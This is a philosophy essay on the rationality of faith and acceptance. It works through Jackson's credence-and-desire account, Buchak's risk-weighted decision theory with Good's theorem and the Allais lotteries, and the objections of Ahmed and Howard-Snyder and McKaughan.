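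A person with a positive cognitive attitude towards a claim takes a stand in favour of it, and the attitude responds to their grounds for thinking the claim true. Belief is the standard example, but Howard-Snyder and McKaughan also allow weaker attitudes. A woman might think a claim twice as likely as each of its three credible rivals. If these four claims are the only possibilities, her credence in it is 0.4. She wouldn't say outright that it is true, but she would rather rely on it than on any of its rivals.

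Faith can withstand difficulties other than new evidence. Howard-Snyder and McKaughan borrow a character from C. S. Lewis's novel *The Screwtape Letters*, a recent convert whose religious life has gone dull. He has learned nothing that counts against Christianity, but he no longer feels like praying. If he prays anyway, he shows the kind of persistence they have in mind.

This theory draws a sensible line between faith and acceptance. The lawyer has no faith in her client's innocence, because she thinks him guilty. The man with the extension has no faith that it will cost £120,000, because he hopes it won't. The theory also suits evidentialists fairly well. Since the cognitive attitude has to respond to grounds, they can ask whether the woman's evidence supports 0.4, as with any other credence. But Howard-Snyder and McKaughan are saying what faith is, not when it is rational, and a gambler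 who is sure that his system works and sticks to it through years of losses meets their conditions.

### Belief, faith and hope

Jackson argues that belief, faith and hope combine confidence and desire in different proportions, and that each can make it rational to act as if a claim is true. On the standard theories of rational action, a strong desire can make up for weak evidence, and vice versa.

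| | Confidence needed | Desire needed | Makes it rational to act as if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | High | None | In most cases |
| Faith | Medium | Medium | In all cases |
| Hope | Low | High | In many cases |

The parent at the frozen lake is one of the exceptions for belief. "None" in the first row means no desire for the claim itself to be true. A student who believes she has failed an exam wishes she hadn't, but she studies for the resit because she wants to pass it. If she stopped caring about the degree, her belief would give her no reason to study. So when Jackson says that belief can keep people going in a marriage or a training programme after their enthusiasm has gone, she must mean that they still want something from it.

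Jackson uses the table to explain how a commitment can survive counterevidence. Suppose someone believes in God, then comes to see the world's evils as evidence against God's existence. She may have to stop believing, but she can still have faith. If her credence falls further, to 0.2, she may still hope that God exists, and keep praying and attending church because it would be so good if he did.

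Hope doesn't justify every risk. Jackson considers a person who hopes that a frozen lake will bear her weight, though it probably won't. She shouldn't cross to shorten her walk, but perhaps she should if her child is trapped on the ice and she can't reach him any other way. Suppose her credence that the ice will hold is 0.2, saving the child is worth 1,000, and her own death would be a loss of 200. Relative to staying ashore, crossing has an expected value of (0.2 × 1,000) − (0.8 × 200) = 40, so she should go. If her death would be a loss of 300, perhaps because she has other children at home, the expected value is −40 and she should stay. Jackson explains the rescue partly by saying that there is more to gain than to lose, but at these odds the gain has to be more than four times the loss.

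But a parent who crosses will crawl to spread her weight, and will tie a rope round her waist if she has one. These precautions make sense only because the ice may break. If she had taken "the ice will hold" as a premise, she would run. In another of Jackson's examples, a teacher puts a habitually late student in a peer-review group because it would be so good if he finished his paper on time. A prudent teacher would likewise line up another reader in case he doesn't.

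"Acting as if a claim is true" can therefore mean two things. One is choosing the act that turns out best if the claim is true, as the parent does when she crosses. The other is leaving the possibility of error out of one's reasoning, as the man with the extension does when he leaves out the lower estimates. Jackson's argument supports the parent's crossing, but only as a bet that fits her credence, like leaving the umbrella at home. Leaving out the possibility of error requires some further reason, such as the need to settle a plan. Jackson's believer with a credence of 0.2 may have good reason to go to church, but it doesn't follow that she should give away her savings, which she might do if she took God's existence for granted.

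Jackson also considers a person of faith who is offered a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true and brings eternal torture if it is false. She suggests that refusing the bet may show that the person has lost faith, or that faith need not lead to acceptance in extreme cases. The second answer is much more plausible, for the same reason that Buchak's bet of a million dollars to win a penny counts only against accepting a claim for every purpose.

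### What is left for the evidentialist to object to?

An evidentialist doesn't object to what the lawyer or the parent on the ice believes. The shipowner whose credence was 0.6 was equally blameless in what he believed, and he could add that he only *accepted* that his ship was sound. But his passengers would be in just as much danger, and since acceptance is voluntary, he couldn't claim that he had no choice. Acceptance therefore removes the conflict with evidentialism about belief, but we still have to ask what a person may treat as settled, and for which purposes.

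Soter suggests that acceptance could fulfil some of the moral duties that philosophers have thought require belief. Adam, in Cusimano and Lombrozo's study, could accept that his friend is innocent while keeping the credence that the police evidence supports. He would then defend the friend to others and wouldn't search the friend's bag. This is a large part of what loyalty requires, and Adam can do it at will. But the friend begged Adam to *believe* him, and he might be hurt to learn that Adam thought he was probably lying, however well Adam behaved. Soter recognises that acceptance has to be robust enough to fulfil such duties, and doesn't claim to have settled particular disputes about them.

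Nor will acceptance help James's climber if only real certainty will steady his legs.

### Can a person rely wholeheartedly on what she doesn't believe?

Alston thinks that a Christian who accepts the doctrines without believing them can pray as faithfully and worship as regularly as one who believes them. But she will get less comfort from her religion than a believer does, and will sometimes suspect that her dealings with God are all in her own mind.

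Soter's account of the psychology suggests that accepting a claim without believing it can also be hard to sustain. In her view, to accept a claim is to stop a contrary belief or a state of doubt from having its usual effects, and to redirect one's thinking. This is easy enough when the claim matters only for an afternoon. Someone who accepts that an unpunctual friend will be on time for lunch just has to turn up and not make other plans. It is much harder for a father who believes that his daughter is lying about something serious but decides to accept her word in general. He has to catch the belief whenever it starts to affect what he notices, says or plans, and he is likely to slip when he is tired or distracted. Even if he never slips, he has to make a deliberate effort to behave as a trusting father would without thinking.

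Soter's evidence is indirect, since it comes from research on how people regulate their emotions. If she is right, a religion is among the hardest things to accept without believing, because it bears on nearly everything a person does. Ruth would find it easier than the father would, because she is in doubt and has no opposite belief to hold back. Practice may also make acceptance easier, and Alston adds that acceptance can turn into belief as a person becomes more involved in a religion. An evidentialist should find this less reassuring than Alston does. If Ruth's credence rises because she has spent years in church, and not because she has learned anything, she will have acquired, more slowly, the belief that Pascal wanted to produce through rituals such as taking holy water.

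Finlay Malcolm and Michael Scott doubt that such a person has faith. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard faith without belief as a form of fictionalism, in which people recite creeds and say prayers for practical reasons without believing what they say. Howard-Snyder replies that this is a problem only if the person thinks the claims are false. Someone who is in doubt but moderately confident may be sincere.

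The creed itself poses a problem because it sounds like a report of belief. Cohen similarly asks whether a jury's verdict declares what the jurors involuntarily believe or voluntarily accept. If it declares what they accept, a juror can honestly vote to acquit a man she suspects. A congregation could understand its creed the same way, but I doubt that most congregations do.

It is also unclear how many people accept a religion without believing it. Alston's impression is that many committed Christians do, but he admits that he has no statistics and relies on what some philosophers have written about their own lives. One of them, Jeff Jordan, describes his faith as a hope. But he also says it is "not a very likely" possibility that Christianity is false, so on a threshold view of belief he may well believe it. William Wainwright is a better example, since he thinks it reasonable to embrace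 Christian theism even if it is no more probable than not. Alston is inclined to reserve the word "belief" for cases without any doubt, though he doesn't insist on it. Malcolm and Scott point out, however, that people happily say they believe a meeting is at three but aren't sure. Fewer people accept a religion without believing it if belief requires less confidence.

### How low can the credence go?

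Howard-Snyder and McKaughan discuss the extreme case of Smith, a woman who builds her life around the Christian story although her credence in it is too small for anyone to write out as a decimal. They give arguments for and against the view that she has faith, and leave the question open.

It would be bewildering to hear a victim of Bernie Madoff's fraud say that he had a one in a billion chance of recovering his money but had faith that he would. Smith, however, treats Christianity as a live possibility, much as people who check their lottery tickets treat winning as one. She might even believe it on Swinburne's view, which is that believing a claim means thinking it more likely than each of its rivals. On that view, a fan who gives a team a 0.2 chance of winning the league can believe it will win, provided she gives every other team a lower chance. Smith can likewise believe Christianity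 if she divides the alternatives into possibilities that are each less likely than it. But almost any claim could pass this test if believers could divide its rivals as finely as they liked, so the test needs some limit on how they divide them.

Smith's case is hard partly because it combines two questions, whether she is pretending and whether she is being reasonable. A low credence doesn't by itself make acceptance a pretence. The lawyer may think her client is very unlikely to be innocent, but she really does cross-examine the witnesses and ask for an acquittal. The father dressed as Santa is pretending because he doesn't rely on the claim for anything that matters; he bought the presents himself. Smith isn't pretending by that standard, because she has staked her whole life on Christianity.

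Whether Ruth is reasonable depends on the stakes, and Jackson sets no minimum credence above zero, so any nonzero credence is enough if the potential benefit is large enough. This raises the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Suppose Ruth's credence in Christianity is 0.2 and its truth would be worth 10 to her, while her credence in a rival religion is 0.1 and its truth would be worth 30. Ignoring any downsides, a Christian life has an expected value of 2 and the rival one of 3, so she should convert to the rival religion, although she thinks it only half as likely to be true. If the truth of a third religion would be worth still more to her, she might have to convert again.

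Jackson could reply that she means hopes people have already built their lives around, and that Ruth would lose her friends, her habits and years of practice if she converted. That is a good reason for Ruth to stay. But someone choosing a religion for the first time wouldn't have that reason, and would still have to compare the prizes.

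## When is it rational to commit before seeing more evidence?

A person comparing religions can read more about them before choosing, just as the woman with the secret could have asked about her friend. Buchak's account concerns this decision about whether to act now or get more evidence first.

Her main example is Mary, who is setting up a business and needs a partner. Mary has worked with Andy for years and has plenty of evidence that he is honest. Then she hears that he is under investigation for fraud. The investigators will report soon, and going into business with someone capable of fraud would be a disaster. Mary could wait for the report, but she has faith that Andy is innocent and makes him her partner at once.

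### What counts as an act of faith

Buchak would count Mary's choice as an act of faith that Andy is innocent if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a *risk* on his innocence. Mary has an alternative, such as a partnership with dependable Bob, which she likes less than a partnership with Andy if Andy is innocent, and more if he is guilty.
2. Mary chooses to commit herself before examining further evidence, rather than to postpone the decision until she has examined it.

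Neither condition determines how confident Mary should be. Like Ann, who told Dan her secret without first asking about him, she should have whatever credence her evidence supports. In a letter to her critics, published in *Lara Buchak replies* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), Buchak says people shouldn't "manufacture high credences" when their evidence doesn't yield them. Clifford might still object that Mary has stopped inquiring too soon.

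The second condition is demanding. Buchak imagines a man who finds an envelope he knows contains evidence about whether his wife is having an affair. He shows faith in her by leaving it sealed, even though he could open it without giving anything up, and even if she gave it to him herself as a test. Opening it for another purpose, such as showing his friends how much he trusts her, would be compatible with faith, as the apologist's research is.

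The condition also helps to identify what a person has faith *in*, since a risky act usually depends on several claims. Someone who gives all her money to Oxfam because she thinks God commands it is taking a risk both on God's existence and on Oxfam's being the most efficient charity. If she is willing to compare charities before she donates, but not to wait for a sign from God, she has faith only in the claim that God exists.

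Meeting both conditions doesn't make an act of faith sensible, since a man who lends his savings to a stranger without asking any questions may meet them too. To defend Mary, Buchak has to explain why Mary shouldn't wait for more evidence, even though a well-known theorem suggests that waiting could do her no harm.

### Why free evidence seems always worth having

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967. It concerns a person who maximises expected utility, updates her credences by the usual rule, and is certain that she will go on doing both. Good proved that if evidence costs her nothing, looking at it before she chooses never lowers the expected utility of her decision. The proof is short:

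1. Suppose the evidence will turn out in one of several ways, E₁, E₂ and so on. The expected utility of any act now is the average of the expected utilities it would have after each finding, weighted by how likely the findings are. (For the same reason, the woman with the secret could not expect asking to raise or lower her credence on average.)
2. Let A be the act that is best on her present evidence. If she chooses now, she gets the expected utility of A.
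3. If she looks first, she will choose whichever act is best given what she finds. That act will be at least as good as A, given the same finding, because A will still be one of her options.
4. So the average value of choosing after looking is at least as great as the average value of A, which by step 1 is the value of choosing now.

In symbols, where B ranges over all the acts open to her:

Σ p(Eᵢ) × max EU(B given Eᵢ) ≥ Σ p(Eᵢ) × EU(A given Eᵢ) = EU(A)

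Looking first has the same expected utility as choosing A now if A would remain a best choice whatever she found. If some possible finding would make another act better than A, looking first has a higher expected utility.

Suppose telling the friend is worth 10 to the woman if the friend keeps the secret and 0 if she doesn't. The woman's credence that the friend will keep it is 0.9, so telling her has an expected utility of 9. Telling her sister, who never gossips but gives poor advice, is worth 8. The mutual acquaintance has a 0.75 chance of vouching for the friend, which would raise the expected utility of telling her to 9.6. If he declines, it falls to 7.2, and the woman should tell her sister. Asking him first therefore has an expected utility of (0.75 × 9.6) + (0.25 × 8) = 9.2, compared with 9 for telling the friend without asking. But if telling the sister were worth only 5, the woman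 would confide in the friend whatever he said, so asking him first would have an expected utility of 9, the same as not asking.

The theorem applies only to free evidence, and most evidence takes time or money to get. It also doesn't apply to people who can't count on themselves to update properly, such as a jealous husband who knows that he will read guilt into an innocent letter. These are familiar reasons to decline evidence. Buchak argues that if expected utility is not the only rational way to evaluate a risk, a person may also decline evidence that is free and relevant, even when they are certain to respond to it rationally.

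### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or toss a fair coin for a chance at $10. On the standard theory, she can prefer the $5 only if a second $5 would be worth less to her than the first. Buchak thinks she might also prefer it because she is risk-avoidant, meaning that she cares more about how badly things could go.

Buchak's theory starts from a different way of working out an expected utility. List the act's possible outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Start with the utility of the worst, since the person is sure to do at least that well. Then add each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. This gives the same answer as the ordinary average. To get the *risk-weighted* expected utility, or REU, put each of those probabilities through a risk function, r, before multiplying:

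REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here p₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or something better, and so on. The function r maps each probability to a number between 0 and 1 and never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 0.5 chance of an improvement counts for only 0.25. The coin toss is then worth 0 + (0.25 × 10) = 2.5 to someone who values every dollar equally, so she takes the $5.

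Her credence in each side is 0.5, as it should be, so she isn't being pessimistic. She would also value a bet on tails at 2.5, whereas a pessimist who thinks the coin will probably land tails should be happy to take that bet.

The same function changes whether the man should take his umbrella. When his credence in dry weather is 0.7, going without it is worth −3 + (0.49 × 6) = −0.06, so he should take it. On the standard theory he could leave it at home once he was more than two-thirds confident of dry weather, but with this risk function he has to be about 82% confident. The consequence that matters for Mary is that risk-avoidant people are easier to talk out of a risk because they need more confidence to take one, according to a passage from Buchak in a class handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019).

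The main reason for thinking that such people can be rational is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, give a version with a hundred lottery tickets, one of which a person draws at random:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Lottery 2 | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
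| Lottery 3 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Lottery 1 to Lottery 2, because it guarantees them a prize, but prefer Lottery 4 to Lottery 3, where neither guarantees one. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences, however she values money. Lotteries 1 and 2 pay the same on tickets 12–100, as do Lotteries 3 and 4, so those tickets should make no difference to either choice. On tickets 1–11, Lottery 1 pays the same as Lottery 3, and Lottery 2 the same as Lottery 4, so the two choices are identical. But if r(p) = p² and each dollar is worth the same, the four lotteries have risk-weighted values of 1,000, 990.1, 12.1 and 20, which fits what people prefer.

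A person with these preferences has a reason to avoid free evidence. Suppose she can find out whether her ticket is one of the first eleven before choosing between Lotteries 1 and 2. If it is, she will choose Lottery 2, since a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,000 is then worth about 1,653 to her. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. Finding out therefore amounts to choosing Lottery 2, but she now prefers Lottery 1. Good's proof fails for her at its first step, because the risk-weighted value of an act need not be the average of the values it would have after each finding.

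### Should Mary wait for the report?

In Buchak's version of Mary's decision, a partnership with Andy is worth 9 if he is innocent and −1 if he is guilty, while a partnership with Bob is worth 7 either way. Waiting for the report does not change these payoffs, and Mary's risk function is r(p) = p².

| | Innocent and cleared | Innocent but accused | Guilty and accused | Guilty but cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
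| Mary's credence | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Commit to Andy | 9 | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Choose Bob | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Wait, then choose | 9 | 7 | 7 | −1 |

Mary's credence that Andy is innocent is 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.9. If the investigators accuse him, it will fall to 0.10 / 0.12 = 0.83. A partnership with him will then be worth only −1 + (0.83² × 10), or about 5.9, so she will choose Bob. If they clear him, she will choose Andy. Before the report comes out, her options have these values:

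- Commit to Andy: −1 + (0.9² × 10) = 7.1
- Wait, then choose: −1 + (0.92² × 8) + (0.8² × 2) = 7.05
- Choose Bob: 7

She should therefore commit to Andy without waiting, even though the report is free. Waiting has a 0.02 probability of saving her from a guilty Andy, but a 0.10 probability of making her lose an innocent one. Buchak calls evidence misleading when it rationally leads a person to do something that turns out worse for her. The investigators in this example are unreliable, since they would clear a guilty Andy four times out of five, and five in six of their accusations would be false.

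If Mary instead maximises expected utility, committing to Andy is worth (0.9 × 9) − (0.1 × 1) = 8. After an accusation it would be worth (0.83 × 9) − (0.17 × 1), or about 7.3, which is still more than Bob. She would choose Andy whatever the report said, so waiting for it is also worth exactly 8, neither better nor worse than committing now.

The two women differ in how easily they would give Andy up. The expected-utility maximiser prefers him to Bob as long as her credence in his innocence is above 0.8, while the risk-avoidant Mary needs a credence of about 0.894. Mary's credence is 0.9, just above her threshold, and an accusation would lower it below that. She does better to commit now because she knows that the report could lead her to give him up. Her advantage is only 0.05, though, and Buchak calls this a toy example.

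### What if the report were more reliable?

Suppose the investigators are more reliable than Buchak's, so that Mary's credences for the four columns are 0.85, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.03. She is still 0.9 confident that Andy is innocent, and the chance of an accusation is still 0.12. But an accusation would lower her credence in his innocence to 0.05 / 0.12 = 0.42, and on either theory she should then choose Bob.

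If she maximises expected utility, waiting is worth (0.85 × 9) + (0.12 × 7) − (0.03 × 1) = 8.46. If she is risk-avoidant, it is worth −1 + (0.97² × 8) + (0.85² × 2) = 7.97.

| | Commit to Andy | Wait, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| Buchak's report, expected utility | 8 | 8 |
| Buchak's report, risk-weighted | 7.1 | 7.05 |
| More reliable report, expected utility | 8 | 8.46 |
| More reliable report, risk-weighted | 7.1 | 7.97 |

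According to both theories, Mary should now wait. She gains more by waiting if she is risk-avoidant (0.87) than if she isn't (0.46), since the report now offers good protection against the outcome she most fears. So risk-avoidance favours not looking only when the evidence is weak, and it makes strong evidence more valuable.

### The cost of waiting

So far waiting has cost Mary nothing. Suppose instead that if she waits and then goes into business with an innocent Andy, she loses *c* in profits from the months she missed. With the more reliable report, the expected utility of waiting falls to 8.46 − 0.85*c*. If *c* is above about 0.54, this is less than 8, and she should commit to Andy at once. For the risk-avoidant Mary, the threshold is about 1.21. A cost of 0.54 is substantial, because an innocent Andy is worth only 2 more than Bob. With Buchak's less reliable report, an expected-utility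 maximiser should commit at once if waiting costs anything.

Sometimes waiting removes an option. Buchak describes a driver who can take ten badly injured patients to hospital in a van that may not start, or one patient in a car that will. If his credence that the van works is 0.8, he can expect to save eight people with it. But if he stops to check the engine, the ten will die before he can leave, so checking amounts to choosing the car.

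James had cases like this in mind when he called an option momentous, and Buchak agrees with him that postponing a decision can itself be a decision. Although James used this point to defend a right to *believe*, she uses it only to defend acting, so the driver doesn't have to be any surer that his van will start.

Delaying a marriage or a religious vocation may bring a milder loss. If a person is right about her future husband, or about God, she goes without something good for as long as she hesitates. But she can often begin without committing herself. A couple can live together first, and Mary could take Andy on for a trial period and drop him if the investigators accuse him. Buchak accepts that provisional arrangements like these count as postponing the decision. A loss therefore counts as a loss from postponing only if it comes from staying free to leave, not just from starting late,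 so such losses are rarer than they first appear.

Waiting may also harm the relationship, because Andy could be hurt to learn that Mary waited for the report. Buchak doubts that this is a separate harm of lacking faith. She suspects that people in Andy's position are usually complaining about something else, perhaps that Mary thinks him less honest than her evidence suggests, or doesn't value the partnership enough. She seems right about what Andy could *fairly* resent. But if he would end the partnership over it, fairly or not, Mary has to take that into account, and an expected-utility maximiser can include it in *c*.

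### Three conditions

Buchak concludes that committing without further evidence is rational roughly to the extent that three conditions hold:

- The person is already fairly confident of the claim.
- Evidence against it would be enough to change her choice, but would not be conclusive.
- Postponing the decision is costly, or she is risk-avoidant.

Mary's confidence matters because the more likely Andy is to be innocent, the more likely bad news about him is to be misleading. But for it to be rational to commit early, the bad news must also be inconclusive. In the two reports, Mary starts with the same credence and has the same chance of hearing an accusation, but she should commit when the accusation would leave her credence at 0.83 and wait when it would leave it at 0.42. And if the delay itself does no harm and she is neutral about risk, Good's theorem guarantees that she can't expect to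 do worse by waiting.

The level of confidence a person needs depends on what she stands to gain and lose. With Mary's payoffs and a free report, the conditions are hard to meet. If an accusation would leave her credence above about 0.89, she would keep Andy anyway, so looking would make no difference. If the chance of an accusation stays at 0.12 and an accusation would take her credence below about 0.81, she should wait. Not looking is strictly better only between those figures. In another of Buchak's examples, where the act is less risky and the reward greater, the bad news would lower the person's credence from 0.89 to 0.05. Drawbacks to waiting widen the range further.

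Buchak also points out that a person is more likely to meet the conditions if she already has a lot of evidence. A woman who met Andy last week might have a credence of 0.9 that he isn't a fraudster, because most people aren't, but one accusation could destroy it. Mary has years of experience to set against the report. So on Buchak's account, most people should investigate first and then stop looking, rather than rely on blind faith. The account doesn't excuse Clifford's shipowner, because a survey of the hull would have been fairly conclusive and he already had doubts about the ship.

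### Does refusing free evidence discredit the theory?

If risk-weighting can make it rational to refuse free evidence, many decision theorists would consider that a good reason to reject risk-weighting. Ahmed makes two arguments of this kind in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of the book in which Buchak develops the theory.

One argument rests on a dominance principle. Mary could plan to choose Andy whatever happens, or she could plan to choose Andy if the investigators clear him and Bob if they accuse him. If they clear him, both plans lead her to choose Andy. If they accuse him, she will prefer Bob. So once the report is in, the flexible plan can't be worse by her own preferences, and it may be better. Yet before the report she ranks it lower. Ahmed finds this kind of ranking very hard to accept. Suppose a woman prefers one lottery ticket to another and can choose between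 two bets on a coin toss. On heads, one bet gives her the ticket she prefers and the other gives her the worse ticket. On tails, both give her the same prize. It seems obvious that she should choose the bet with the better ticket, but Buchak's theory allows her to prefer the other.

Buchak replies that "the investigators accuse Andy" covers two possibilities. In one, Andy is innocent and Mary does better with him than with Bob. Buchak accepts a dominance principle only for fully described possibilities, and at that level neither plan dominates the other. Before the report, Mary can see that an accusation might lead her to do something worse. Afterwards she will see things differently, but Buchak denies that either view is better, except that one happens to match the facts.

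This is consistent but odd. Mary doesn't want to read the investigators' report, even though she knows in advance that she won't regret reading it, whatever it concludes. Ahmed thinks it should worry her that she can foresee this.

His other argument is that a risk-avoidant person will pay to avoid information. Suppose a messenger is about to hand Mary the report, but will hold it back until she has signed if she pays him 0.04. Committing to Andy is then worth 7.06 to her and waiting is worth 7.05, so she pays. Her twin, who has the same credences and utilities but maximises expected utility, reads the report without paying and still chooses Andy. The twin ends up 0.04 better off whether Andy is innocent or guilty. Ahmed's own example uses the Allais lotteries with larger prizes. A man pays a dollar not to learn which group his ticket belongs to and ends up with a dollar less than a million,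 while a woman who maximises expected utility gets the full million.

In her book, Buchak answers that the risk-avoidant person isn't doing worse than he could have done. If Mary reads an accusation, she will switch to Bob, so the twin's plan isn't open to her. Ahmed objects that the plan is open to her, since the only thing stopping her from reading the report and still choosing Andy is that she won't want to. He compares her to a man who would like one glass of wine but refuses it because he knows that after one he will want another. The man may be wise to refuse, but he misses out on the one glass because he would predictably change his mind. Ahmed's argument is stronger, because it would be strange to say that Mary has no choice about whom to work with after she has read the report.

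Two papers from 2015 make similar points. Rachael Briggs argues in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that preferences like those in the Allais puzzle can lead people to adopt a plan that does worse than some alternative in every possible state of the world. Richard Pettigrew argues in *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory* that the standard theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can, if we describe outcomes in more detail. For example, winning nothing after turning down a certain $1,000 could be a worse outcome than winning nothing in a lottery that never guaranteed a prize. Buchak replied that year in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that neither argument succeeds, but she grants that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory.

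These objections count more against the theory than against Mary's decision. She does worse than her twin only if she *pays* to avoid the report. If she makes Andy her partner before the report comes out, she gets what her twin gets. Her twin may also commit early, since she values committing and waiting equally, at 8.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Choosing Bob after an accusation is the safer plan, because it gives up some chance of the best outcome to reduce the chance of the worst. If even a risk-avoidant person thinks the extra safety isn't worth it, someone who is neutral about risk will think so too. The risk-neutral person will therefore stick with Andy after an accusation, and it won't matter to her whether she hears it before or after she commits. So when a person is choosing between one risky act and one safe one, as Mary is, and the evidence can come out only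 for or against the risk, a risk-avoidant refusal to look never conflicts with expected utility. Buchak similarly says that even if risk-avoidance is irrational, commitment can protect a risk-avoidant person from the effects of misleading evidence. A critic of risk-weighting could accept this and say that Mary is right to sign early because she knows she is too easily frightened.

### Does Mary owe it to the truth to look?

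Even if Mary has good practical reasons not to read the report, she may be failing as an inquirer. Buchak's earlier paper, *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), separates the practical question from the epistemic one. A defender of risk-avoidance might therefore say that avoiding free evidence can be practically rational, but that a person who wants to know the truth should always look at it.

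Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this compromise doesn't work. They treat gathering evidence as an action that can be judged epistemically by how well it serves the aim of having accurate credences. For example, a scientist is inquiring responsibly if she refuses to run a quick test because it would destroy the only sample she has for a more thorough test later. They argue that if it is rational to be risk-avoidant in pursuing other goals, it should also be rational in pursuing accuracy. Evidence can lead a person further from the truth, as an accusation would if Andy is innocent, so someone who gives extra weight to that risk may do better epistemically by not looking.

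Campbell-Moore and Salow conclude that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding free evidence can be epistemically *commendable*. They leave open whether to accept this or reject risk-avoidance because of it. For anyone who thinks that inquirers should never turn away free and relevant evidence, the result counts against Buchak's theory. It conflicts with a duty like the one van Inwagen proposed, never to ignore evidence relevant to one's beliefs. It doesn't threaten evidentialism about credences, because their main argument assumes that people who do look at the evidence will update in the usual way.

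### Is this what faith is?

Howard-Snyder and McKaughan have a different complaint. On their own theory, faith requires a lasting disposition to rely on a claim, and they doubt that Buchak's definition picks out the same thing. Some of their objections are easy to meet. Her early definition required only that a person *prefer* to commit herself before seeing more evidence, and they point out that one can prefer eating a fresh slug to eating a bucketful of rotting worms without being committed to eating slugs. Buchak now avoids this problem by defining faith in terms of what a person chooses.

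They also reject her requirement that the person be uncertain, because it would mean that no one could have faith in a very trustworthy friend while certain that he would keep a secret. They may be right about the word "faith", but this makes little difference to when it is rational to commit before seeing more evidence, since a person who is certain has no use for more.

Their worry about credences matters more in practice. People had faith long before mathematicians began to develop the idea of conditional probability in the seventeenth century, and plenty of people today would have no idea what number to put on God's existence. Buchak can reply that credences model how confident people are, and that people don't have to calculate them. But her defence of Mary depends on how far unfavourable evidence would lower Mary's confidence. If Bishop is right that Ruth's evidence supports no credence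 at all, we can't calculate whether she would gain by looking for more, so we can't use Buchak's conditions to judge whether her commitment is rational.

Howard-Snyder and McKaughan's most serious objection is to the idea that faith requires people to be closed to further evidence when they decide what to do. They change the story of the envelope so that the husband works for the same company as his wife, and his job is to check whether employees who claim to have worked late really did. He has to open the envelope. Buchak can allow this, because he isn't opening it to decide whether to stay married. But suppose he would leave his wife if it proved that she was having an affair. Howard-Snyder and McKaughan think he could still have faith in her, and they give three reasons:

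- He can be committed to the marriage without being committed to it whatever he learns.
- Being willing to look may *express* his faith, if he expects the contents to vindicate her.
- The goods that come from committing to a marriage and sticking with it don't depend on his refusing to look.

They are right that faith need not be unconditional. Buchak herself allows that a person of faith may give up if the counter-evidence is strong enough, so it would be odd if faith required refusing even to look at it. Their point about vindication is less convincing. A husband who opens the envelope with a smile, sure of what he will find, does seem to have faith in his wife. But if he says he can't decide whether to stay with her until he has read it, she could reasonably answer that he doesn't trust her.

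Buchak leaves open which evidence a person must be willing to forgo to have faith. If it were all possible evidence, faith would almost never be rational, because some possible finding would nearly always be conclusive enough to be worth having. If it were only the evidence available at the moment, a suspicious husband could have faith in his wife simply because there were no private detectives to hire. As a compromise, she suggests the kinds of evidence that people can normally get, but she doesn't commit herself to this answer.

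Buchak's conditions for rational faith suggest another answer. Under these conditions, a person should ignore evidence that could discourage her without settling the matter, and look at evidence that would settle it, unless waiting for it would do too much harm. A husband who followed this advice would ignore gossip about his wife but open an envelope that he knew contained proof one way or the other. He would then be acting without faith by Buchak's definition, although most people would say he had shown plenty of it by ignoring the gossip.

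## Why keep a commitment when the evidence turns against it?

Suppose the risk-avoidant Mary makes Andy her partner before the investigators report, and they then accuse him of fraud. In Buchak's 2017 paper, Mary can't help hearing the result. Her credence that Andy is innocent falls from 0.9 to 0.83, and a partnership with him is now worth 5.94 to her, while one with Bob is still worth 7.

Mary could foresee this. Before the report, she slightly preferred a plan to keep Andy whatever the investigators said (7.1) to a plan to switch to Bob if they accused Andy (7.05). Now that they have accused him, she prefers leaving Andy by a much wider margin.

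### Which Mary should decide?

The two preferences differ because switching eliminates the risk of a guilty partner only after the accusation. Before the report, planning to switch would reduce Mary's chance of ending up with a guilty partner only from 0.10 to 0.08, since these investigators usually clear guilty people. After the accusation, switching reduces it from 0.17 to zero. As the Allais lotteries showed, a risk-avoidant person will give up a lot for a guarantee, but much less to make a bad outcome slightly less likely.

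The later Mary knows everything the earlier one knew and has also read the report. Buchak accepts that the later Mary's credences are better, but she denies that either view is the better one to act on, as she does for the decision whether to read the report. Mary can't tell whether the accusation is true, so Buchak thinks either choice is rationally permissible.

After the accusation, Mary could reply that her credence of 0.83 already allows for the chance that the accusation is false, and that she still prefers Bob. Buchak considers the suggestion that credences should already account for misleading evidence, but answers that they don't remove the conflict. She calls it a surprising fact that more evidence does not always lead to better action. Critics of risk-weighting will find this unconvincing, because Mary's twin, who maximises expected utility, would keep Andy after the accusation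 without a commitment. So Mary needs a further reason to follow her earlier plan.

### Integrity over time

One reason, according to Buchak, is that people who always act on their latest evidence can end up abandoning projects they are able to complete. Suppose a graduate student is able to finish her degree but will have ten progress reviews, each with a 10% chance of going badly through bad luck. If one bad review is enough to make her leave, she has only a 35% chance of finishing (0.9¹⁰). Leaving may be reasonable on any one of these occasions, but a policy of leaving after a bad review would probably prevent her from finishing.

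Buchak says a person who keeps her commitments in such periods has integrity over time, since her actions fit together into one project. The person gives up another kind of integrity, the fit between what she does and how confident she is at that moment. Buchak thinks this loss is tolerable if one cares more about a person's whole life than about any moment in it, and the mismatch is likely to be temporary.

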